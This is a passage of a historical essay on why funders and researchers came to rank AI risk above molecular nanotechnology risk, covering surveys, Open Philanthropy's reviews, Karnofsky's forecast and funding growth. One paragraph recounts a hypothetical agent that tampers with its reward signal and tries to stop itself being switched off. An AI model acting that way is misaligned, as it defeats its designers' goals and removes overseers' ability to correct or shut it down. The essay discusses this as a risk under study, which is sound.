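Small percentages like these depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they had to answer in percent, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". The figure of 5% recurs in these surveys for both AI and nanotechnology weapons, and some respondents may mean little more by it than "unlikely, but worth mentioning". This may partly explain the tie in 2008.

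Who is surveyed matters about as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, while the audience's was between 40% and 60% before the event began. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, as the Oxford participants had chosen to spend four days on it. The question was also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced since 2023.

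In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the published estimates and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They accept that averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors, but only when people judge independently. Conference participants have been listening to the same speakers and tend to share the same biases.

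They also warn against multiplying medians, which the two-factor formula invites. Take three invented people:

| | Arrival | Danger after arrival | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Second person | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Third person | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the median estimate of arrival by the median estimate of danger gives 5%, but the median person's estimate of the total risk is 1.8%. Surveys that ask for the two factors separately can therefore give a misleading total, and so can the calculations above.

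The main problem in tracking opinion on nanotechnology is a lack of data. AI researchers answered nearly the same questions in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, so the surveys show when their opinions changed. The nanotechnology questions from 2008 were not repeated in a similar series, so surveys cannot show whether opinion changed in 2009 or 2015.

The change in ranking probably helped cause this gap. Once people stopped regarding nanotechnology as a leading danger, they had less reason to pay for surveys about it, and Ord had little reason to separate it from the other small risks. Without new estimates, it is harder for people to notice reasons to change their minds. When the Ottawa laboratory began to place carbon atoms, no panel of experts was making regular forecasts that it could have updated.

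## One funder's parallel reviews of AI and molecular manufacturing, 2014 to 2016

The surveys asked different people about the two technologies in different years. Open Philanthropy reviewed both between 2014 and 2016, judged them by the same criteria and published much of its reasoning, so its records are the closest thing to a controlled comparison from the period.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began inside GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Its staff judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria effective altruists also use. A serious risk could therefore rank low if others were already dealing with it adequately, or if nobody could identify useful work to fund.

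### Where the two technologies stood by early 2015

By June 2014 the staff had finished neither review. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger ranked the leading candidates in his order of preference: biosecurity (chiefly pandemics), geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI. A review of nanotechnology was still on his to-do list.

Berger worried less about natural dangers such as asteroids than about man-made ones, partly because of a calculation. Modern humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If they had faced a 10% chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The natural risk is therefore probably below 10% per 10,000 years. New technologies have no such record, so the argument applies to nanotechnology as much as to AI.

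He was still unsure about AI. Most academic AI researchers seemed to see little danger in powerful autonomous machines, and his instinct was to defer to them, although he had not found a rigorous public assessment defending that view. Karnofsky wrote in a note on the post that he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work even if it had a fairly low chance of making a difference. He also wanted to know whether AI researchers had good reasons for their inaction or had never looked into the matter, and he guessed the latter.

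That autumn Nick Beckstead, who was still working at Bostrom's institute, took on further reviews under contract, as Open Philanthropy announced. By March 2015 the staff had completed their investigation of molecular manufacturing. According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, biosecurity was then the top priority, and AI belonged to the group just below it. In a spreadsheet from about the same time, GiveWell compared all the risks side by side. These are its entries for the two technologies:

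| | AI | Atomically precise manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Priority (1 is highest) | 2 | 4, "not prioritized" |
| Overall risk | High | Medium |
| Most damaging scenario | A very powerful AI with the wrong values: "highly uncertain but plausible" | Grey goo: "very unlikely but somewhat uncertain" |
| Next most damaging scenario | Someone uses powerful AI to disrupt world politics: "highly uncertain but quite plausible" | A global war with weapons from nanofactories: "highly uncertain but plausible" |
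| Openings for a donor | Highly uncertain, because a large donor had just arrived | Few known |

The staff described both a misaligned AI and a global war with nanofactory weapons as "highly uncertain but plausible" over the next 100 years. They rated AI the greater risk overall, but priority followed risk only loosely. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids, had the same priority as AI despite a medium-low risk rating, because there seemed to be good work to fund. Nuclear weapons had a lower priority despite a medium-high risk rating, because few good funding opportunities remained. Molecular manufacturing therefore ranked near the bottom largely because there was nothing to fund.

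### The reviews of 2015

Open Philanthropy published Beckstead's review in June 2015 as a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helps the staff decide what to study further. He relied mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler and Phoenix, who were advocates of molecular manufacturing; Jones and Moriarty, who were critics; and Adam Marblestone of MIT, who also advised Open Philanthropy on science. Beckstead read documents from Drexler and listened to three audiobooks, one of them by Drexler.

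Beckstead did not try to settle whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, which he thought would take much more work. The people he interviewed generally found some form of it plausible in principle, though they disagreed about materials, methods and dates. He knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation, and he gave no probability that the technology would arrive by any particular year.

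The interviews did give a reason to wait. Everyone he spoke to thought someone who followed the field closely would be extremely unlikely to be surprised, unless a government developed the technology in secret, and they disagreed about how likely that was. A funder with years of warning would lose little by monitoring the field and acting later, and Marblestone recommended regular monitoring.

There was also little safety work to support. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making molecular manufacturing safe, though several existed for AI. He suggested that engineers could design nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. Beckstead thought that policy research might achieve little until scientists agreed about feasibility. Funding research on the technology itself would hasten both its benefits and its dangers, and he was unsure whether that would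 be good. He concluded that the field received little attention but did not yet pose a significant risk.

He was making a judgement about 2015, and did not suggest that nanofactories would be harmless if they came. A month earlier he had asked Bostrom about nanotechnology. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom was still troubled by arms races in nanotechnological weapons and the deliberate release of grey goo, and thought that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. Bostrom also mentioned the danger that better computer hardware made with nanotechnology could speed up the arrival of powerful AI. He had put nanotechnology first in 2002, and his estimate of how dangerous it would be if it arrived seems to have changed much less than the attention he gave it, since most of his remarks about safety research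 that day concerned AI.

The review of AI came out the same year and drew on far more work. The staff had discussed the subject informally for several years, interviewed three senior computer scientists, and read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an online debate about the book. In Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they reported that they had looked hard for good arguments against preparing for the risk and found those they met "largely unconvincing". Many critics, for example, attacked the idea of a machine that becomes conscious and resentful, which was not what Bostrom feared.

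The staff argued for the danger mostly from general reasoning. People dominate other species, probably because of their intelligence, and that advantage evolved fairly quickly, so a modest further gain might matter a great deal. A machine that learns from experience and runs much faster than a brain could change too quickly for trial and error. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because they know its materials and the limited conditions it will face, but nobody knew how to do the same for a machine that acts in a wide range of situations. The staff also gave a reason to doubt a sudden jump, which was that chess programs had taken decades to go from the level of the best few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

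The funder's staff agreed with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, that the critics had mostly missed the strongest arguments. Russell had written that nothing proves AI or grey goo will end the world, but that worry does not require proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Grey goo might pass that test too, so the test does not explain why the funder treated the two technologies differently. The reviews differ more clearly on practical questions. AI had research agendas to support, and the staff thought that progress might be surprisingly rapid and leave society unprepared, whereas molecular manufacturing had no agenda and the experts expected plenty of warning.

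In September 2015, *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky, 2015) reported that the organisation had raised the priority of AI and did not plan to prioritise molecular manufacturing in the near future. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reported that AI had since become a major priority, and that he and Beckstead would both spend much of their time on it.

### At least 10% in 20 years

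On 6 May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also yield an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

He looked at surveys first. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the most-cited AI authors had given a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, and thought they might have extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the recent surge of money and researchers into the field. He had also considered estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, but had learned little from them about when machines would match its abilities.

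Karnofsky relied most on long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei (now chief executive of Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Over several months the three had been listing what they called core open problems, the kinds of human reasoning that no researcher had yet reproduced in a machine. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky concluded from their work that the list was not clearly long and that one solution might deal with several problems at once. He also concluded that no problem clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a probability of at least 10%.

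Karnofsky based his forecast partly on deep learning's results. He cited the advances in image recognition, speech recognition, Atari games and Go as suggestive evidence that one approach could work on many tasks. He thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of the same generality, would produce transformative AI. His estimate would have been lower if, for example, the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower odds. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, because he could see several difficult steps, some involving slow experiments and regulatory approval.

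He then asked whether any other development might change the world as much in the same period. His candidates included far better control over the human body and brain, very cheap clean energy, and radically improved manufacturing, with atomically precise manufacturing as an example. Apart from pandemics and some political and cultural shifts, he doubted that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI. He thought AI was nearly alone in combining these conditions:

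- The field was dynamic and had made striking recent progress.
- There was a live hypothesis about how a fairly small number of further breakthroughs could extend that progress to a transformative technology.
- Nobody could name a concrete, clearly relevant obstacle to that hypothesis.

Molecular manufacturing did badly on all of these in 2016. Laboratories had made little progress with mechanosynthesis, experts disagreed about how to achieve molecular manufacturing, and Jones had published a list of six obstacles to it in 2005.

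The condition about obstacles is somewhat unfair to Drexler, though. Jones could list the weak points of a nanofactory because Drexler had described one in detail. Nobody had a design for transformative AI, so its critics had less to attack. Karnofsky's advisers tried to make up for this by listing the open problems themselves, but he did not publish their list with his forecast, so his readers could not check whether it was short.

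He added that unexpectedly strong progress in AI could speed up almost any other development on his list. This resembles Bostrom's old view that superintelligence would bring nanotechnology, and it gave a funder worried about nanofactories another reason to work on AI.

### The importance of the forecast

The forecast mattered less to the choice between the two technologies than its prominence suggests. Karnofsky wrote that without it AI "would probably still be a focus area" of Open Philanthropy, though a lower priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post about the philanthropic opportunity published the same day, he went further, writing that he would consider the cause important enough to be a focus area even if he thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible.

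Three of the five people Beckstead interviewed thought dangerous molecular manufacturing was more than a decade away, and the organisation did not make it a focus area. Karnofsky said he would have kept AI on the list even if he had expected it to be similarly distant. If he was right about himself, the difference in expected dates cannot fully explain why the organisation worked on AI and not molecular manufacturing, but it would explain why AI became the most demanding priority instead of one among several.

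His other reasons were the size of the stakes and the work available. He could think of no other development as likely to transform the world in that period with such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident with AI was not highly likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions. He also worried that a government or terrorist group could gain enormous power by using AI to develop some other technology. People had much the same fear about nanofactories, but he did not want misuse to dominate thinking about AI.

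Tractability had long been his biggest reservation about AI, because he thought transformative AI would look so different from current systems that early safety research would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast, since a system built that soon would probably resemble current ones, and partly because researchers had shown him specific problems to work on.

Karnofsky's example of such a problem started from DeepMind's Atari program. A much more capable system with access to the world outside the game might discover that it could tamper with the device that reports its score, then set the reward to its maximum and try to prevent anyone from switching it off. In a strict sense, this would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. The behaviour might not appear until the system was sophisticated enough to carry it out, so a system that passed every test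 could still be dangerous in use. Nothing like this had happened by 2016. Karnofsky was extrapolating from a real method, so the example combines a laboratory result with the older theory.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four months later, Karnofsky's long Open Philanthropy piece *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* described how his views had changed. He had first heard about the dangers of AI in 2007 from people who followed Yudkowsky. He had accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible, that it might transform society, and that nobody had a reason to assume it would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the worry, and he took this as a sign that the experts had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to state.

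In 2011 Karnofsky began to suspect that he knew the counterargument, and in May 2012 he set it out in a long critique of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) distinguished AI that works as a tool from AI that works as an agent. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It displays a route, and a person decides whether to take it. If advanced AI could work the same way, much of the danger Yudkowsky described would never arise, because the machine would not be pursuing any goal.

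He also rejected an argument he often heard from the institute's supporters, that the stakes were so vast that even an extremely small chance of success made it the best charity. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and accepted much of the criticism. He said the complaints were either correct or had never been clearly answered in writing.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking foolish, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Before *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he skimmed it and thought its message was very similar to the one the institute had been promoting without much success, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

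Public figures praised the book, and Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 confirmed his impression. By then he believed that the risk was real and that he had been wrong to think the experts were holding back a good reply. He called this new understanding of the experts' silence the most important factor in his change of mind between 2012 and 2015.

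Learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning was among the other factors that changed his mind. Both affected his argument about tools, because reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep networks are hard to inspect, whereas he had guessed that people could generally make an algorithm's reasoning transparent. He had known in 2012 that he might be wrong on both points but thought it unlikely. The new methods therefore affected his view of the danger as well as his view of when AI would arrive. However, he remembered the general excitement about these methods changing his mind, and he did not mention any experiment in which a system had done harm.

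His view of how soon transformative AI might come changed significantly during 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real. The change helped make AI risk his organisation's main new commitment.

His reasons can be sorted by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Kind of evidence | What persuaded him | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reaction | The reception of *Superintelligence*, and the weakness of the objections to it | His belief that experts had a good reply |
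| Results | Reinforcement learning, opaque deep networks, and progress that made AI look nearer | His hope for safe tools, and his sense of urgency |
| Theory | The arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and later some specific technical problems | His view of the stakes, and of whether work now could help |

Some of his reasons are not in the table. The institute had become better organised, and he had come to trust effective altruists more. He had also read a lot of history and was struck by how often thinkers such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reached correct but unpopular conclusions by fairly simple reasoning. This made him more willing to take a logical argument seriously when its conclusion sounded strange.

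The theory hardly changed over these years. Karnofsky had understood the basic argument since 2007, so its content cannot explain why he was persuaded in 2014. The researchers' reaction to the argument removed his main reason for doubting it. The argument was still necessary, because without it the researchers would have had nothing to react to.

The researchers may also have been reacting to deep learning. *Superintelligence* appeared two years after AlexNet, when AI was in the news and large companies were competing to hire people who could train neural networks. A book about powerful machines would have sounded less plausible in 2010. If the timing explains why people received the book well, laboratory results persuaded Karnofsky indirectly as well as directly, and the two effects can't be separated using his account. The surveys limit this explanation, since AI researchers as a group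 had not become more worried by 2016 and did not expect human-level AI sooner. But Karnofsky was impressed by how few good objections they had, which could be true even if few of them were convinced.

In September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the dangers of advanced AI. The questions were partly technical and partly social, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science, so the silence of computer scientists was weak evidence that the worry was mistaken.

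The same lesson could have helped Drexler, whose work also fell outside the established fields. Beckstead noted that it was hard to find nanoscientists who knew it well. But the few who did, above all Jones and Moriarty, had raised detailed physical objections, while Karnofsky thought the critics of *Superintelligence* had often missed the point. This difference would count for more if Open Philanthropy had itself examined the objections to molecular manufacturing, which it had not.

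### How reliable the record is

Karnofsky wrote his account afterward and marked parts of it "as I recall", but several older texts support it. According to GiveWell (2010), he already saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute a good use of a donor's money. He remembered the same mixture of views six years later. The March 2015 update called the Puerto Rico conference a major reason for taking AI more seriously and mentioned no benchmark. Older texts give less support to his recollection of how reinforcement learning affected his argument about tools.

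The decision also depended heavily on Karnofsky. He said that Open Philanthropy gave great weight to its leaders' judgement. In June 2014 Berger would have spent less on AI than on either of the two causes he ranked above it, so the same evidence might have led to a different list if he had been in charge.

The advisers behind the forecast were, in Karnofsky's words, "close friends" whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He based his view on many undocumented conversations and said he could not expect to convince an outsider. In early 2016 the staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25 conversations. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the possibility of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He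 shared a house with Beckstead, and judged that his changing social circle had played a real but fairly minor part in his view.

Beckstead had worked with Drexler at Bostrom's institute and disclosed this in the review. He also admitted that he had concentrated on Drexler's perspective, because so few other people had worked on the subject. Any resulting bias would probably have favoured molecular manufacturing, which makes the decision to leave it aside more credible. But at the institute Beckstead had also worked among people who had worried about AI for years, and that could have biased the comparison towards AI.

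The funder also looked only briefly at molecular manufacturing, while its work on AI included years of discussion, a conference, dozens of interviews and a separate study of timing. The ranking partly explains this difference, because a funder spends less time on a cause that looks unpromising. A short investigation is then unlikely to find reasons to rank the cause higher.

### Accounts from two other people

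Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, defended the Singularity Institute to Karnofsky in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011), more than a year before AlexNet, deep learning's breakthrough. He wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a powerful AI if it behaved in ways people didn't expect. He admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how far off such an AI was. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

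Tallinn and Karnofsky agreed about the uncertainty but disagreed about whether it was a reason to hold back. Tallinn's support evidently did not depend on expecting AI soon. He did appeal to expert opinion, quoting Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, as telling AI developers that they should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky had found endorsements of this kind missing, and one was apparently not enough for him.

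Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, had previously worked at Bostrom's institute. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk given a year after the forecast, Dewey (2017) restated it as a more than 10% chance by 2036, so that the deadline would not move each year. He said short timelines still looked plausible. He also thought the prospects for useful work had improved, because finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected.

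By then results were influencing which projects the organisation chose. Dewey illustrated the danger of unreliable systems with a photograph of a panda altered so that a neural network would misclassify it. He thought Open Philanthropy could make the biggest difference if AI came early, so a major test for any project was whether it would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years.

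## When money, institutions and people moved toward AI risk

When Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2015, the Singularity Institute had already existed for fifteen years and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for ten, both on very little money. Spending on AI risk then doubled two years in a row. If deep learning's results caused this growth, there should have been little growth before AlexNet's success in autumn 2012.

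### The organisations and their first aims

Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about a superhuman AI, and at first they saw no need to guard against one. In its 2002 appeals, the institute described the Singularity as the best use of charitable money and asked, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Gleiberman (2023) quotes these appeals in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper on that movement's origins.

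The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which took that name in 2013, turned towards preventing harm in 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. That was about three years after Yudkowsky changed his mind. Beard and Torres say he founded the institute in 2005, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists tax returns from 2000 onwards.

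In December 2002, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation devoted to nanotechnology's dangers, because they wanted governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing. At that time, the Singularity Institute had barely begun to think of AI as a danger.

The Future of Humanity Institute began with a gift from James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), a small part of the gift paid for a few researchers for three years. They worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or lengthening life, and on what copying a brain into a computer would require. They also studied catastrophes, and Drexler was an early recruit.

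Ough writes that the staff gave AI more of their time in the early 2010s, as a long slump in AI research eased, and largely wound down the work on enhancement. Bostrom was then writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, but its chapter on AI outgrew the others and became *Superintelligence*. Ough's account is some of the best evidence that progress in AI led people who already knew the arguments to focus on AI risk. But he names no particular result that prompted the shift, and he was writing after deep learning had become famous, when it would be easy to overestimate its influence.

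Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who defended the Singularity Institute to Karnofsky in 2011, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in Boston in 2014. The philosopher Huw Price, another founder of the Cambridge centre, traced the idea for it to a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011, the year before AlexNet. During the ride, Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

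### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's gift

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, six months after *Superintelligence* came out. The guests included leading AI researchers from universities and companies, and people from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes. The two groups had previously had little contact.

The institute also published an open letter that called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter mentioned avoiding "pitfalls" but not extinction, and the research priorities attached to it covered unemployment, the law on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as well as the long-term control of very capable machines. Researchers could therefore sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument. The letter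 is good evidence that safety had become a respectable subject but weak evidence that AI researchers expected a catastrophe, which fits the surveys of 2016.

Days after the conference, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for such research. That was almost six times what the whole field had spent in 2014. Ough calls the gift the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The institute held a competition, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with some of the money from Open Philanthropy.

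### Yearly spending

For these years, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives the Singularity Institute's finances from its tax returns. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an article on an effective altruism website, estimates total funding for all organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence.

| Year | Singularity Institute/MIRI: donations received | Singularity Institute/MIRI: spending | Whole field: spending |
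|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.76m | $0.64m | |
| 2011 | $0.66m | $0.96m | |
| 2012 | $1.01m | $1.31m | |
| 2013 | $1.33m | $0.70m | |
| 2014 | $1.24m | $0.95m | $1.75m |
| 2015 | $1.58m | $1.65m | $3.28m |
| 2016 | $2.28m | $1.76m | $6.56m |
| 2017 | $5.85m | $2.12m | $10.5m (forecast) |

In 2014 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work on AI safety. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme on it, though most were tiny. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind was probably next, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had joined at the end of the year.

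Research grew more slowly than spending. Several researchers left MIRI and Oxford for DeepMind and OpenAI, where the article assumes each cost about $300,000 a year. It notes that a lightly funded researcher who moved could become about ten times as expensive in these figures while doing much the same work.

The amounts that eight philanthropic funders gave in 2025, as listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), add up to about $566 million, more than 80 times the 2016 total. Some of that money is counted twice because funders give to one another. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put the 2024 total at $111 million, but it defined the field differently, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth from 2024 to 2025.

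Nanotechnology organisations were smaller than those working on AI risk even before most of this growth. In 2013 the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 and, according to its tax return (*Form 990*), gross receipts of $950,048. MIRI's revenue that year was $1.72 million, about twice Foresight's. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. Foresight also ran conferences and prizes covering much of nanotechnology, so only part of its budget went to molecular manufacturing, and even less to its dangers.

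Foresight's revenue had reached $9.36 million by 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*. Foresight had by then added programmes on ageing, neuroscience and AI, and it now makes grants for AI safety, so the revenue did not reflect a revival of interest in assemblers. Drexler also turned to AI, publishing a long report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, at Bostrom's institute in 2019.

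### The test of dates

| Year | AI risk | AI results | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute founded | | Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* |
| 2002–03 | Yudkowsky decides that AI is dangerous | | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology founded; Congress drops the study of molecular manufacturing |
| 2005–06 | Future of Humanity Institute opens | | National Research Council places Drexler's work outside the mainstream |
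| 2012 | Cambridge centre founded | AlexNet | |
| 2013 | | Atari program | Foresight's revenue is $814,135 |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute founded; *Superintelligence* | Google's ImageNet error falls to 6.7% | Phoenix puts worldwide spending at $1 million a year |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter, Musk's gift | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | Open Philanthropy decides not to prioritise it |
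| 2016 | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Nobel Prize for molecular machines |

A small group had committed itself to AI risk well before 2012. When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Singularity Institute that February, the institute had four full-time employees, paid between $36,000 and $80,000, and housed a few research fellows. It hoped to assemble a team to build a "Friendly AI". Its main donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. The institute's spending doubled between 2010 and 2012, when AI had produced no striking results, so only arguments can have drawn these people in.

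The results explanation fits the years right after AlexNet poorly. The institute's spending fell by almost half in 2013 and did not pass its 2012 level until 2015. Part of the fall happened because the institute gave up its yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and its income from services dropped from $295,000 to about $1,000. Donations rose by a third in 2013, which could support the results explanation, but they fell slightly in 2014.

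The research had not changed much either. In 2014 MIRI's technical agenda still placed little emphasis on deep learning, according to the 2017 article. MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical questions about ideal reasoning, which they would have had just as much reason to study without AlexNet.

The rapid growth in spending came in 2015 and 2016, after the book and the conference. Spending doubled in 2016, but most of the increase came from money promised before AlphaGo beat Lee that March. The 2017 article assumes that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016 and 31% in 2017. On that schedule, $7 million of grants would add about $2.6 million to spending in 2016, or roughly four fifths of the year's $3.28 million increase. Musk had promised the money in January 2015, nine months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

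The results can have influenced that gift only through AlexNet, the Atari program or the general excitement around them. The companies' own safety research certainly came after the results. DeepMind and OpenAI hired safety researchers because they were building powerful systems, and such jobs would not have existed in 2010.

Nanotechnology had lost much of its scientific standing by 2006, before AI risk attracted much money, though people who studied existential risks lost interest in it more slowly. The money for AI risk was not diverted from safety work on molecular manufacturing, which had never had much funding. The donors who paid for AI research after 2014 were mostly new to existential risk or already favoured AI.

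### Waves of existential risk studies

Beard and Torres explain the history through successive communities, each with its own values and methods. They describe three overlapping "waves" and say that many scholars moved from one to another without greatly changing their views.

By one account, transhumanists created the field of existential risk studies. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risk partly by the loss of that future. They needed powerful technologies to reach it, so they had a strong reason to study how those technologies could go wrong. Effective altruists joined after 2009, bringing money, recruits and their method of ranking causes. More recently, researchers from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science have moved from treating each danger separately to studying how failures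 in connected systems build on one another.

The growth from 2014 to 2016 fits well with the arrival of the effective altruists. Beard and Torres credit the movement with helping to found the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley centre. Their account also explains how AI risk could attract so much money while AI researchers' estimates of the danger stayed flat, because these donors ranked causes partly by how neglected they were.

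Effective altruism expanded a commitment to addressing AI risk that others had made first. Campos and Schiff write that a group at Oxford coined the movement's name in 2011, when the Singularity Institute had been working on AI for eleven years and Tallinn was already defending it. Global poverty was still the most popular cause in the movement's own surveys of the mid-2010s.

Neglect cannot explain why AI risk attracted more support than nanotechnology risk, because molecular manufacturing was at least as neglected. Beard and Torres mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, which already had large budgets. The difference between AI and nanotechnology must come from how important and how tractable people thought each problem was.

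The whole field of existential risk was obscure. Beard and Torres repeat Bostrom's 2013 observation that scholars had published far more papers about dung beetles than about human extinction. The field was so small that one donor or one successful book could transform it.

### Gleiberman's account of transhumanist aims

Gleiberman is more hostile. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and argues that its leaders took over an agenda that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their friends had promoted since the late 1990s, including superintelligence, human enhancement and space settlement. In her view, they came to talk about safety because open enthusiasm for such technologies had put people off.

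Her main evidence for a deliberate strategy is a 2002 paper by the transhumanist James Hughes, who advised the movement to win public support by promising that technology would be safe and fairly shared. She also borrows the idea of "inoculation", in which people admit a project's faults early to protect it from stronger criticism later. In her reading, someone who says AI could kill everyone unless the right people build it has already assumed that somebody should build it. She adds that many of the movement's main donors had invested in AI.

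The early history supports her claim that the people who worried about AI risk had first wanted advanced AI. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, the Singularity Institute began by trying to hasten AI, and the Oxford institute began with human enhancement. In 2015, Bostrom still thought that never developing machine intelligence would be a tragedy.

Her point about investors explains the change in ranking better than the transhumanists' enthusiasm does, since by the 2010s there were AI companies to invest in and hardly any working on molecular manufacturing. The transhumanists had been just as enthusiastic about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had once planned to work on it, and Bostrom expected a superintelligence to use it to end disease and poverty. If transhumanists drew attention to the dangers of whatever they wanted built, nanotechnology should have stayed near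 the top beside AI.

Yudkowsky's own conduct also doesn't fit well with a calculated change of image. He turned against his earlier designs in late 2002, the year of Hughes's advice, but then spent years arguing that nobody knew how to build AI safely, which is a poor way to attract investment in it. Some of the donors now fund efforts to restrain AI. Tallinn is providing about $34 million for the 2026 main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund's bulletin lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. This doesn't settle what anyone intended in 2005, and a critic could say that rules on AI favour the companies already ahead, but it does make it hard to describe the whole effort as promotion.

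### Overlapping causes

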